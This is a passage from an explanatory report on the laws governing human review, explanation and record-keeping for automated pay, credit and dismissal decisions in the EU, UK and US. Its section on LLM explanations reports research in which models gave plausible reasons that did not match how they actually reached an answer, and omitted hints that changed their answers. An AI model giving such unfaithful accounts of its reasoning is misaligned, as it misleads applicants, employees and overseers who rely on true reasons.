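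The ruling could also affect companies that sell pay software. A vendor that calculates a salary for a named employee is in much the same position as SCHUFA if the employer almost always adopts that figure. A market rate for all analysts in Munich is different because it is not specific to any one analyst. A disagreement rate as low as the one IBM reported for its managers would give a European court reason to look closely, but would not settle the case.

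### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to pay and dismissal in three cases that drivers brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that humans had made these decisions, because a specialist team had investigated and two of its members had to agree before closing an account.

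A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had provided too little evidence of what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, even though Uber's procedure had the form of a four-eyes check.

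The court also found that Uber's systems for assigning trips and setting fares made automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. It reached similar conclusions about Ola, which used earnings profiles and fraud scores. In 2021 the lower court had found that Ola made some deductions from drivers' pay without human intervention.

The drivers mainly won information about how these systems worked. The court didn't order Uber to have a person approve each fare, which would be impossible when a driver has seconds to accept a trip. A platform can still argue that automated pricing is necessary for its contracts with drivers. If a court agrees, a driver can get a human review of a fare only after the trip.

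### Whether the review comes before or after

Lawmakers have since added rules for particular kinds of decision. The table shows when each one requires a human.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force; reform under negotiation | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
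| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply to pay and credit from 2 December 2027 | Someone must be able to step in, but need not approve each decision | No right to human review |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 | Yes, for suspending or closing accounts and similar harm | Yes, including for pay |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Applies from 20 November 2026 | No | Yes |
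| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | Only for decisions that use sensitive data, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| Colorado's AI law | Replacement starts on 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| California's privacy rules | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | People can sometimes opt out of automation | Sometimes, in place of the opt-out |

Of these seven rules, only the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and the UK act ever require a person to take part in a pay, credit or dismissal decision before it takes effect, and each does so for a limited set of decisions. An employer or lender that wants independent challenge before commitment will usually have to arrange it voluntarily.

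A right to later review leaves most errors in place if few people use it. If borrowers asked for review as rarely as patients and doctors appealed Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, even a perfect reviewer would leave 177 of every 200 wrong loan refusals uncorrected.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets safety rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU. It classes a system as high-risk if it assesses an individual's creditworthiness or makes decisions affecting the terms of someone's work, which should include pay. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud and systems that assess loans to companies.

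Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

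Neither article requires anyone to approve each raise or loan in advance. The Act does have such a rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not extend this four-eyes rule to pay or credit.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027. The change covers employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

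Under the amended text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore install a pay tool in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

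### Platform work and consumer credit

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through an app, whether or not they are employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and any other decision that would harm the worker as much. For other decisions that software makes or supports, including those on pay, the worker can ask for an explanation and then a review. The platform must answer within two weeks.

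The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. These evaluations could reveal a pay bias that no driver can see from a single fare, though possibly two years after it began.

A directive takes effect through national law, and countries often miss the deadline for passing that law. When a country misses it, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber, but can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

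The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, though not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a borrower can repay, the borrower can ask for human intervention. This entitles the borrower to get an explanation, give their own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses an application after an automated assessment, it must tell the applicant about this right.

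The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. A borrower doesn't have to prove that the decision was solely automated, so the lender can't avoid the right by having a clerk sign the refusal.

### Britain, Colorado and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still need a person's involvement beforehand unless an exception applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the new definition, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how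 far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

If the 3% raise counts as a significant decision, a British employer could therefore let software decide it and give the employee a person to complain to. An employer in France would generally need a human to make the decision, unless an exception applied.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It would have let people appeal when a high-risk system refused them a job or loan, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The new law also offers human review after an unfavourable decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. A lender could argue that reviewing a refusal of a $300 loan costs more than the loan is worth.

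California's privacy rules apply mainly to larger businesses. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, and must generally let them opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse the opt-out for decisions on pay and work assignments if the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Much consumer lending falls outside the rules because a federal privacy law already covers the data. Many people in California will therefore have no right to human review of pay or lending decisions, although both appear in the rules.

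### What makes a review meaningful

These laws require a reviewer who can change the result, several of them explicitly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. None of the laws fully requires independence, but the Platform Work Directive comes closest by protecting reviewers from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the software.

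The reviewer must also be competent, which was part of Uber's problem in Amsterdam. Competence requires knowledge of the model as well as general experience. A loan officer may know a great deal about borrowers but not know that the model's default estimates are off by six percentage points on average, as they were in Tiwari's lending prototype. California's definition covers both, counting a human as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

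Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the AI Act's duties into questions for developers. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's LLM may lack the technical details it needs, and that the employer using the tool may then struggle to oversee it. Employers would have the same problem with a pay tool built this way.

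The laws cover time in the least detail, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) lists time explicitly, together with authority, competence, independence and information. An organisation can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time. A clerk who has to review 300 loan applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If reading one properly takes six minutes, the work takes 30 hours, so the lender needs either four clerks or a smaller number of reviews.

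The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a stricter standard. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions. It also describes the time before an output takes effect as critical, because a person can still prevent the harm. The EDPS says the document isn't a legal interpretation. Many reviewers would fail the EDPS's test. In the European Commission's experiment, most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI. The law would probably regard their choices as human because they made them themselves, but their involvement did not improve the results.

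### The token reviewer

Article 22 gives lenders an incentive to add a token human reviewer. A borrower may have the right to human intervention when software alone refuses a loan, but loses that right if a clerk takes part in the refusal, because the decision is no longer solely automated. A lender could therefore reduce its customers' rights by employing someone to click "confirm" 2,000 times a day.

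European regulators' 2018 guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach. But a borrower who receives a refusal signed by a clerk cannot see whether the clerk read the file. The Uber drivers learned how weak the reviews of their cases were by going to court, and few people will do that over a loan of a few thousand euros.

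Broader wording avoids much of the problem. The Consumer Credit Directive covers assessments that involve automation, and the Platform Work Directive covers decisions that software makes or supports, so adding a token reviewer doesn't remove anyone's rights under either. The broader wording costs companies more, since nearly all lending now involves some automation, but the extra cost may be modest because they need to review only the decisions that people dispute.

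SCHUFA may also make token review less useful. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the ruling to mean that a decision is solely automated if the automated output was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. On this reading, an employer could comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

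Under this reading, an accurate tool can make a careful reviewer look careless. If 97% of a tool's recommendations are right, a reviewer who checks every file thoroughly will accept at least 97% of them, unless she wrongly rejects some. Her acceptance rate will be close to that of a reviewer who accepts everything. A court that looked only at this rate would penalise the employer for buying an accurate tool. It would do better to examine how the reviewer handled the 3% of recommendations that were wrong.

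### Proving automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and they doubt that this requirement will be easy to enforce.

Part of the difficulty is that the duty falls on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer (the employer or bank) decides how many files each reviewer handles, which affects how tired she is by the afternoon. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty can plausibly be read into it for the causes that deployers control. They also worry that providers will treat awareness as a matter of displaying a notice. A pay tool could show the sentence "You may rely too much on this recommendation" above every figure,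 and managers would soon stop reading it.

A single wrong decision also proves very little. Suppose reviewers working alone wrongly refuse 30% of a certain kind of good loan application, and reviewers who see a wrong AI recommendation refuse 50%. The software has clearly made them worse. But of every 50 applicants refused with its help, 30 would probably have been refused anyway, so the chance that it caused any one refusal is only

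(50 − 30) / 50 = 40%.

An applicant who had to show that automation bias was more likely than not the cause would lose, even with perfect data about the reviewers, which she would almost never have. Recreating the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could examine what the reviewers learned about automation bias, or check the time stamps for signs that they had stopped paying attention.

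It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75% and the selection fails the provider's test. A reviewer may still conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. Nobody can easily tell whether she relied too much on the tool's choices or judged them correctly. The same problem arises with raises, since two sensible managers may disagree about whether an employee deserves 3% or 4%.

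Pressure to avoid automation bias could make reviewers too distrustful of a system's advice. The Act does not mention this opposite bias, algorithm aversion, so a provider that fears a fine has a reason to design a system that encourages people to reject its advice. Some of the harm would fall on borrowers and employees. In the Commission's experiment, professionals already departed from fairly accurate recommendations nearly half the time.

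An employer or bank can produce better evidence than an outside expert because it can test its reviewers before anyone complains. The planted errors described earlier would reveal the difference between the two reviewers who both accept about 97% of recommendations. If one catches 60 of 100 wrong proposals and the other catches two, the employer knows that only the first is meaningfully checking them. The results would also be more convincing to a regulator than a training certificate, provided the employer acted on them.

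## What must be explained and recorded

An employee who wants to dispute a 3% raise needs a short explanation she can understand, while a regulator who wants to know whether an analyst really checked the raise needs evidence saved at the time. The law treats these needs separately, and an organisation can meet one without meeting the other.

### Three accounts of one decision

An organisation may have to give three accounts of the same decision. The first is a statement of reasons, which gives the affected person the facts that decided their case. The second is a description of how the system treats everybody. The third is a decision record, which contains the proposal, the evidence, the reviewer's findings, any changes and the name of whoever made the final commitment, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened.

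Suppose a lender refuses a $15,000 loan because its model puts the applicant's risk of default at 26%, above a cut-off of 23%. The table compares the three accounts of this refusal with those of the 3% raise.

| Account | Refused loan | 3% raise |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Debt payments take 45% of your income | Your pay is already close to the market rate |
| Description of the system | The model estimates the risk of default from 18 facts, and the lender refuses applicants at 23% or more | The software combines the rating, the market rate and the budget |
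| Decision record | The application, bank statements, model version, 26% estimate and reviewer's notes | The rating, job record, software version, analyst's objection and final decision |

Each account can be accurate even when another is misleading. If a clerk entered the applicant's monthly debt payments as $1,800 instead of $1,300, the description of the model is still correct, and high debt is still the reason the lender refused her. The mistake appears only in the record, where an auditor can compare the figure with the bank statement. But the full record would be a poor answer to an applicant who wants to know whether paying off her car loan would help.

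### The EU right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her implied that her credit was very good. It refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy.

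Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges that produced each value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

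The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), requiring a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still give an explanation when its system is complex. The agency in this case also had to explain why its actual assessment of CK, the person assessed, differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

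The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The lender in the example could write, "We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had taken less than 38% of your income." This is useful if the 45% is correct, but if a clerk mistyped it, the applicant needs to see the figure and have it corrected. The GDPR gives her a separate right to a copy of her data.

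Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe a similar distinction between recourse, where a person changes her circumstances to get a different result, and an appeal against a decision based on faulty data. They add that a person needs somewhere to take her objection and a process for reviewing it.

A lender can also choose which change to mention. Perhaps the applicant would have got the loan with either lower debts or a different postcode. A letter that mentions only the debts would be true, but it would leave out the postcode, which she was most likely to contest.

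Like Article 22, the right in Article 15 generally applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A low raise may not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

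Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will probably be of little use for pay and credit before December 2027, when the Act's rules for high-risk systems in those areas start to apply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. This duty comes mainly from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Cohen writes in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either list the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

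The reasons a lender gives must be the factors it actually considered or scored. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulation B requires less detail than the European ruling in one respect. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time or how long would have been enough.

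But the stated reason must be the actual one, not just a close match. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and enough income. The bank could not determine whether his income would continue. It should not write "insufficient income", because his current income was sufficient, or "immigration status", if that was not why it refused him. The article suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". Employees at the student lender Earnest made this kind of error when they picked another reason because the real one was missing from their menu.

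The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars applying these rules to AI but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In the 2022 circular, it told lenders that they could not excuse a failure to comply by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the 2023 circular, it warned them not to rely on a sample checklist that didn't contain the real reason.

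The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents because the bureau had decided not to issue guidance in general. The bureau did not question the content of any of them. A lender with an opaque model now has less official advice, but it must still give specific and accurate reasons because the withdrawal did not repeal that duty.

The bureau changed Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the rule ends liability under the ECOA for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these concerns the reasons in a refusal notice. KPMG (2026) notes that other federal and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update*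 (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the rule was still pending in August and that Illinois had adopted its own disparate impact standard for credit.

A lender can therefore give a specific and truthful reason without revealing an unfair effect. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending. Rental history might be what lowered an applicant's score, but the notice would not show whether the model penalises one racial group more than another for similar histories.

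Colorado's new AI law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). However, National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that a federal court order temporarily restricts the law's enforcement.

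No general federal law gives an American employee a similar right to the reasons for a small raise. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB told employers that consumer reporting law could apply to algorithmic scores they bought from other companies for employment decisions. It withdrew that circular on the same day as the others.

### When an AI's stated reasons are not the real ones

An LLM can write a convincing justification for almost any recommendation. It produces both by predicting text, so if it recommends a 3% raise and then explains why, it predicts what a sensible argument for 3% would look like. That argument may not match the calculations that produced the 3%. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may do better, since the written steps can influence the answer, but those steps can still leave something out.

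Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a simple example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal calculations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible, but it did not describe the method the model had used.

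*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), also from Anthropic, tested whether models that reason in writing mention hints added to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but the lending experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions when an applicant's religion changed a decision, and So and Imas found one involving a CEO's bonus.

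A lender that copies an LLM's explanation into a refusal notice may therefore give a false reason in good faith. Good faith does not make the explanation adequate, because Regulation B requires the actual reason and the European ruling requires the principles the company actually applied.

The lender can test the explanation by changing the fact it names. Suppose an LLM recommends refusing the $15,000 loan and cites the applicant's debts. The lender runs the application 20 times, because an LLM's answers can vary, and gets 18 refusals. It then changes her debt payments in the application from 45% of her income to 30% and runs it another 20 times. If refusals drop to three, her debts mattered. If there are still 17 refusals, the lender has little basis for naming debt as the main reason.

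*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses a similar method to look for discrimination. Barach's software replaces a person's protected characteristics, and facts closely linked to them, with those of an advantaged group. It then scores the person again and checks whether the decision changes. Barach tested it on American census records, treating a high income as a favourable decision. Reviewing 5% of the decisions, chosen this way, found 55% of the people whose protected characteristics had counted against them, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

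The study also shows why a list of influential factors can mislead. Barach measured the share of a score's total influence that came from protected characteristics. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.265 at identifying decisions that those characteristics had changed. The size of the change in score scored 0.963. An applicant may be so far below the cut-off that removing a highly influential factor would not change the decision, while a minor factor can decide a borderline case.

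The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because Barach defined a biased decision as one that changes under the same kind of test. The method also misses any proxy that isn't on the list. It still gives better evidence than asking the system whether it discriminated.

For refusal notices, it is safer to let a simple formula or written rules produce the recommendation and use the LLM only to word the explanation. The lender can then calculate which facts lowered the applicant's score the most. A human decision-maker can also adopt a reason if she has checked it and would refuse the loan because of it. If she only signs the notice, the lender is still relying on the LLM's explanation of its own recommendation.

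### Pay transparency in the EU

European pay law gives employees more information about groups than about individual decisions. The main law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/970* (2023), or Pay Transparency Directive, requires employers to give staff easy access to the criteria they use to set pay and decide raises. These criteria must be objective and gender-neutral. Countries may exempt employers with fewer than 50 workers from disclosing the criteria for raises. An employer that cannot find out what its pay software takes into account will struggle to disclose its criteria.

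An employee can also ask for her own pay level and the average pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. The employer has two months to answer. Suppose the employee who now earns $61,800 learns that the women in her category average $60,900 and the men $63,700. She now knows the gap is 4.4%, but not why she got a 3% raise. The published criteria may include the market rate and her rating, but the directive doesn't require the employer to send her a letter explaining how it combined them in her case.

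Employers with at least 100 workers must also report their gender pay gaps, though countries can phase this in. Those with 150 or more report first, by 7 June 2027. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions hold:

- the average pay of men and women in any category differs by at least 5%;
- objective, gender-neutral criteria do not justify the difference;
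- the employer has not corrected it within six months of the report.

The gap is the difference between men's and women's average pay, divided by men's average pay. If men average $62,000 and women $58,500, the gap is 3,500 / 62,000, or 5.6%. A joint assessment could show that the software repeats old inequalities, but only after the employer has paid people unequally for some time.

The threshold also misses slow biases. Suppose men and women start on equal pay and the software gives men average raises of 3.1% and women 2.9%, as in the earlier example. After *n* raises the gap is

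1 − (1.029 / 1.031)ⁿ.

The pay gap first exceeds 5% after 27 annual raises, so an employer that waited for the directive to trigger an assessment could underpay a woman for most of her career.

The rules on proof may give employers a stronger reason to keep records. If an employee shows facts that suggest pay discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The employer must also prove this if it has broken its transparency duties, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor. An employer that saved only the final pay figure would have trouble proving two years later that sex played no part in it.

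Most EU countries missed the 7 June 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The table shows the position on 20 November, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026).

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| National law in force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
| Adopted but not yet in force | Finland |
| Some duties in force | Austria and Belgium (parts of the public sector), Czechia (ban on pay secrecy), Estonia and Poland (mainly recruitment) |
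| No new national law in force | The other 15 |

Spain's law took effect on 19 November as a government decree that parliament still had to confirm. RTVE's *La Diputación Permanente aprueba la subida del sueldo de los funcionarios* (2026) reports that parliament confirmed it a week later. The Spanish law is stricter than the directive in places. Reporting starts at 50 employees, and, according to National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency Spain's Completed Transposition Sets New Employer Obligations*, employers must correct unjustified gender differences within six months.

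National laws also differ in how quickly an employer must answer an employee's request. Deloitte lists eight days in Malta, one month in Lithuania and two months in Greece and Spain. Germany has published no draft and still relies on a 2017 law. Under that law, only employees at firms with more than 200 staff can ask, and the employer has three months to reply.

### What organisations have to keep

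The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric identification systems, but not for pay or credit systems. An employer's log might therefore show only that the software ran on 3 March and returned a figure of 3%. It could omit an objection that an analyst made by email.

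Six months is also short compared with the time people have to complain. According to Deloitte, Spanish employees have three years to bring an equal-pay claim, counted from the day the discrimination ends. If an employee is underpaid for five years, the employer may need evidence from eight years earlier. The table shows how much minimum periods vary.

| Rule | What must be kept | Minimum period |
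|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs of a high-risk system | 6 months |
| EU AI Act | Provider's technical documentation | 10 years |
| US Regulation B | Consumer credit applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months after notice of the decision |
| US securities rules | Auditors' records of their work | 7 years |

The strictest record-keeping duties for payments often come from accounting law. Since 1977, companies listed in the United States have had to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They also need controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's authorisation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year and keep evidence to support the assessment. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests the controls.

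These duties are the same whether a person or an AI agent prepares the payment. Suppose an auditor picks 25 supplier payments and asks who approved each one. If the clerk phoned every supplier but didn't record the calls, the auditor has no good evidence that the control worked. The company needs to show that the clerk approved the $20,000 payment to that account, and that the agent could not release it without her approval.

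Accounting controls are a poor way to check whether pay is fair. If the head of department approved a 3% raise for a woman and payroll paid 3%, the books are correct, even if the software recommended 5% for a man whose work was equally good.

Financial regulators also need records to find weaknesses that many banks share. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across major economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked common definitions and comparable data. A bank that records the model and vendor behind each loan decision can at least find every loan affected by a fault, and a regulator could ask several banks to run the same search.

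### A record of the low raise

A record can include every event without showing what went wrong. Kurz and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the same payment. In both, the software puts the bank's costs before the customer's time.

In one version, the bank had authorised that priority. In the other, it had told the software to put the customer first, but somebody reversed the priorities when passing the instruction on. The transaction records are identical because the amount, time and result are the same. A reviewer can detect the error only if the record includes both the rule the bank approved and the rule the software applied. The same problem could arise in pay if the board approved raises of up to 5% and an administrator set the software's limit to 3%.

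The table shows what an adequate record of the 3% raise could contain. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Raise of 3%, from $60,000 to $61,800; version 1, saved 3 March |
| Proposer | Pay software, release 4.2, run by the employee's manager |
| Evidence | Dated copies of her rating, job record, market rate and the department's budget |
| Rules | The pay policy the board approved and the settings the software used |
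| Software's reason | Pay close to the market rate; a rerun with a higher market rate produced a larger raise |
| Reviewer | Analyst in the pay team who does not answer to the manager or share the department's budget |
| View before seeing the proposal | 4% to 6% |
| Objection | 5 March: she took over a departed colleague's clients in January, which the job record omits; recommends 5% |
| Evidence for the objection | Manager's email of 11 January assigning her the clients |
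| Manager's reply | Accepts the facts, but a new employee will take the clients on 30 June |
| Decision and reason | Head of department, 12 March: 3% raise plus a single payment of $600, because the extra work is temporary |
| Outcome of the objection | Fact accepted, 5% raise refused |
| Commitment | 20 March: letter issued after a check that it matched the approved version 2 and the remaining budget |
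| Reasons given to the employee | Exact text of the letter |
| Follow-up | Analyst to check on 1 July whether the clients have moved |
| Storage | Who may read the record, and when the company will delete it |

The $600 is half a year of the difference between a 3% and a 5% raise. A reader of the record may think the head of department should have paid more, but can see what she knew and why she chose 3%. If the employee still has the clients in July, the reason for refusing the 5% no longer holds. With a shorter record, such as "3%, reviewed, approved", nobody would know to check whether the employee still had them.

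The record should also show that the employee took on the extra work in January and that the analyst learned of it on 5 March. Without the later date, the software might appear to have ignored information that nobody had given it. Kurz and colleagues recommend storing both dates whenever an event and its entry in the record happen at different times.

A loan record needs mostly the same fields, with the applicant's documents as evidence and the refusal notice as the final text. Kurz and colleagues recovered five chosen facts about the outcome from each of 47 complete records. The records therefore held those facts, but the test doesn't show whether a busy auditor would interpret them correctly.

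### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

A credit agency has a fair reason to keep its formula secret, since competitors could copy it and applicants might learn to manipulate their scores. In Dun & Bradstreet's case, the EU court did not dismiss this concern, but it required a company that relies on trade secrecy to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The court also ruled out laws like Austria's, which had excluded trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

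This compromise protects secrets better than it serves applicants who need a quick answer. In a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK enough information. The European ruling came more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna. A lender or employer that buys software can avoid some of this delay by requiring access to explanations and logs in its contract with the vendor.

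Privacy is a stronger argument against keeping everything. The record of the raise contains an employee's rating, her manager's remarks and perhaps her colleagues' pay. Under the GDPR she can generally obtain a copy of her own personal data, but not automatically her colleagues' data. The company can keep their figures in a separate, restricted file and store only a reference to it in her record. The company also needs a deletion date for the personal data, because EU law does not allow keeping such data indefinitely in case it becomes useful.

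Averages can reveal individual pay too. If only one man works in a category, the average male pay is his salary. Under draft laws described by Deloitte, Bulgaria would send the figure to a union or the equality body, while France would refuse to disclose it. The Bulgarian approach protects the man's privacy and still lets the union or equality body check whether a woman has a claim.

Governments also disagree about the cost. Telecinco's *Nueva ley de transparencia salarial* (2026) reports that Sweden suspended its pay transparency bill in March 2026 because of the administrative burden on employers. It also cites an estimate by the European Trade Union Confederation that failing to apply the directive would cost women €4.8 billion to €7.2 billion a year. The confederation represents workers, and its figure depends on how much the directive would narrow the pay gap, which is uncertain.

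An employer's cost depends mostly on how much people have to type. If each of 10,000 raises took five minutes to document, the work would take about 833 hours, or $50,000 at $60 an hour. Software can save the versions, dates, evidence and settings automatically, so people would write only objections, replies and the reasons for decisions. Most raises would have no objection. A small employer without such software could reasonably keep a full record for disputed or unusual raises and a much shorter one for the rest.

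### Records written to defend a decision

People who expect a lawyer to read their notes may write them for the lawyer. A manager might replace "I had already promised the rest of the budget to someone else" with "the raise reflects a balanced assessment of performance". The new wording is safer for the employer but nearly useless to anyone trying to find out what happened. An analyst may also stop writing objections if he sees that the legal department treats each one as a liability.

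LLMs make this problem worse because they can produce a polished justification in seconds. A manager who has decided on a 3% raise can ask a chatbot to justify it, but could have got an equally fluent case for 5%. An employer can test this by asking the chatbot to justify each figure from the same file. If both cases are equally good, the chatbot's text is not evidence for either figure.

The seven-step procedure gives some protection, because the analyst records his range before he sees the proposal and nobody can alter a saved version. The head of department should also enter her reason at the time she decides. A manager can still write a misleading reason, but he cannot tailor it to a later complaint.

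The company can also compare a sample of records with other evidence. If a manager gives "limited budget" as the reason for 12 low raises but finished the year with $40,000 unspent, someone should ask him about it.

An honest record of the analyst's objection can sometimes help an employee sue the employer, particularly if the head of department ignored a valid objection. But where European law puts the burden of proof on the employer, a missing record can hurt the employer too. An entry showing that the head of department accepted the new fact, paid for the temporary work and set a date to check again is much better evidence than one written after the claim arrived.
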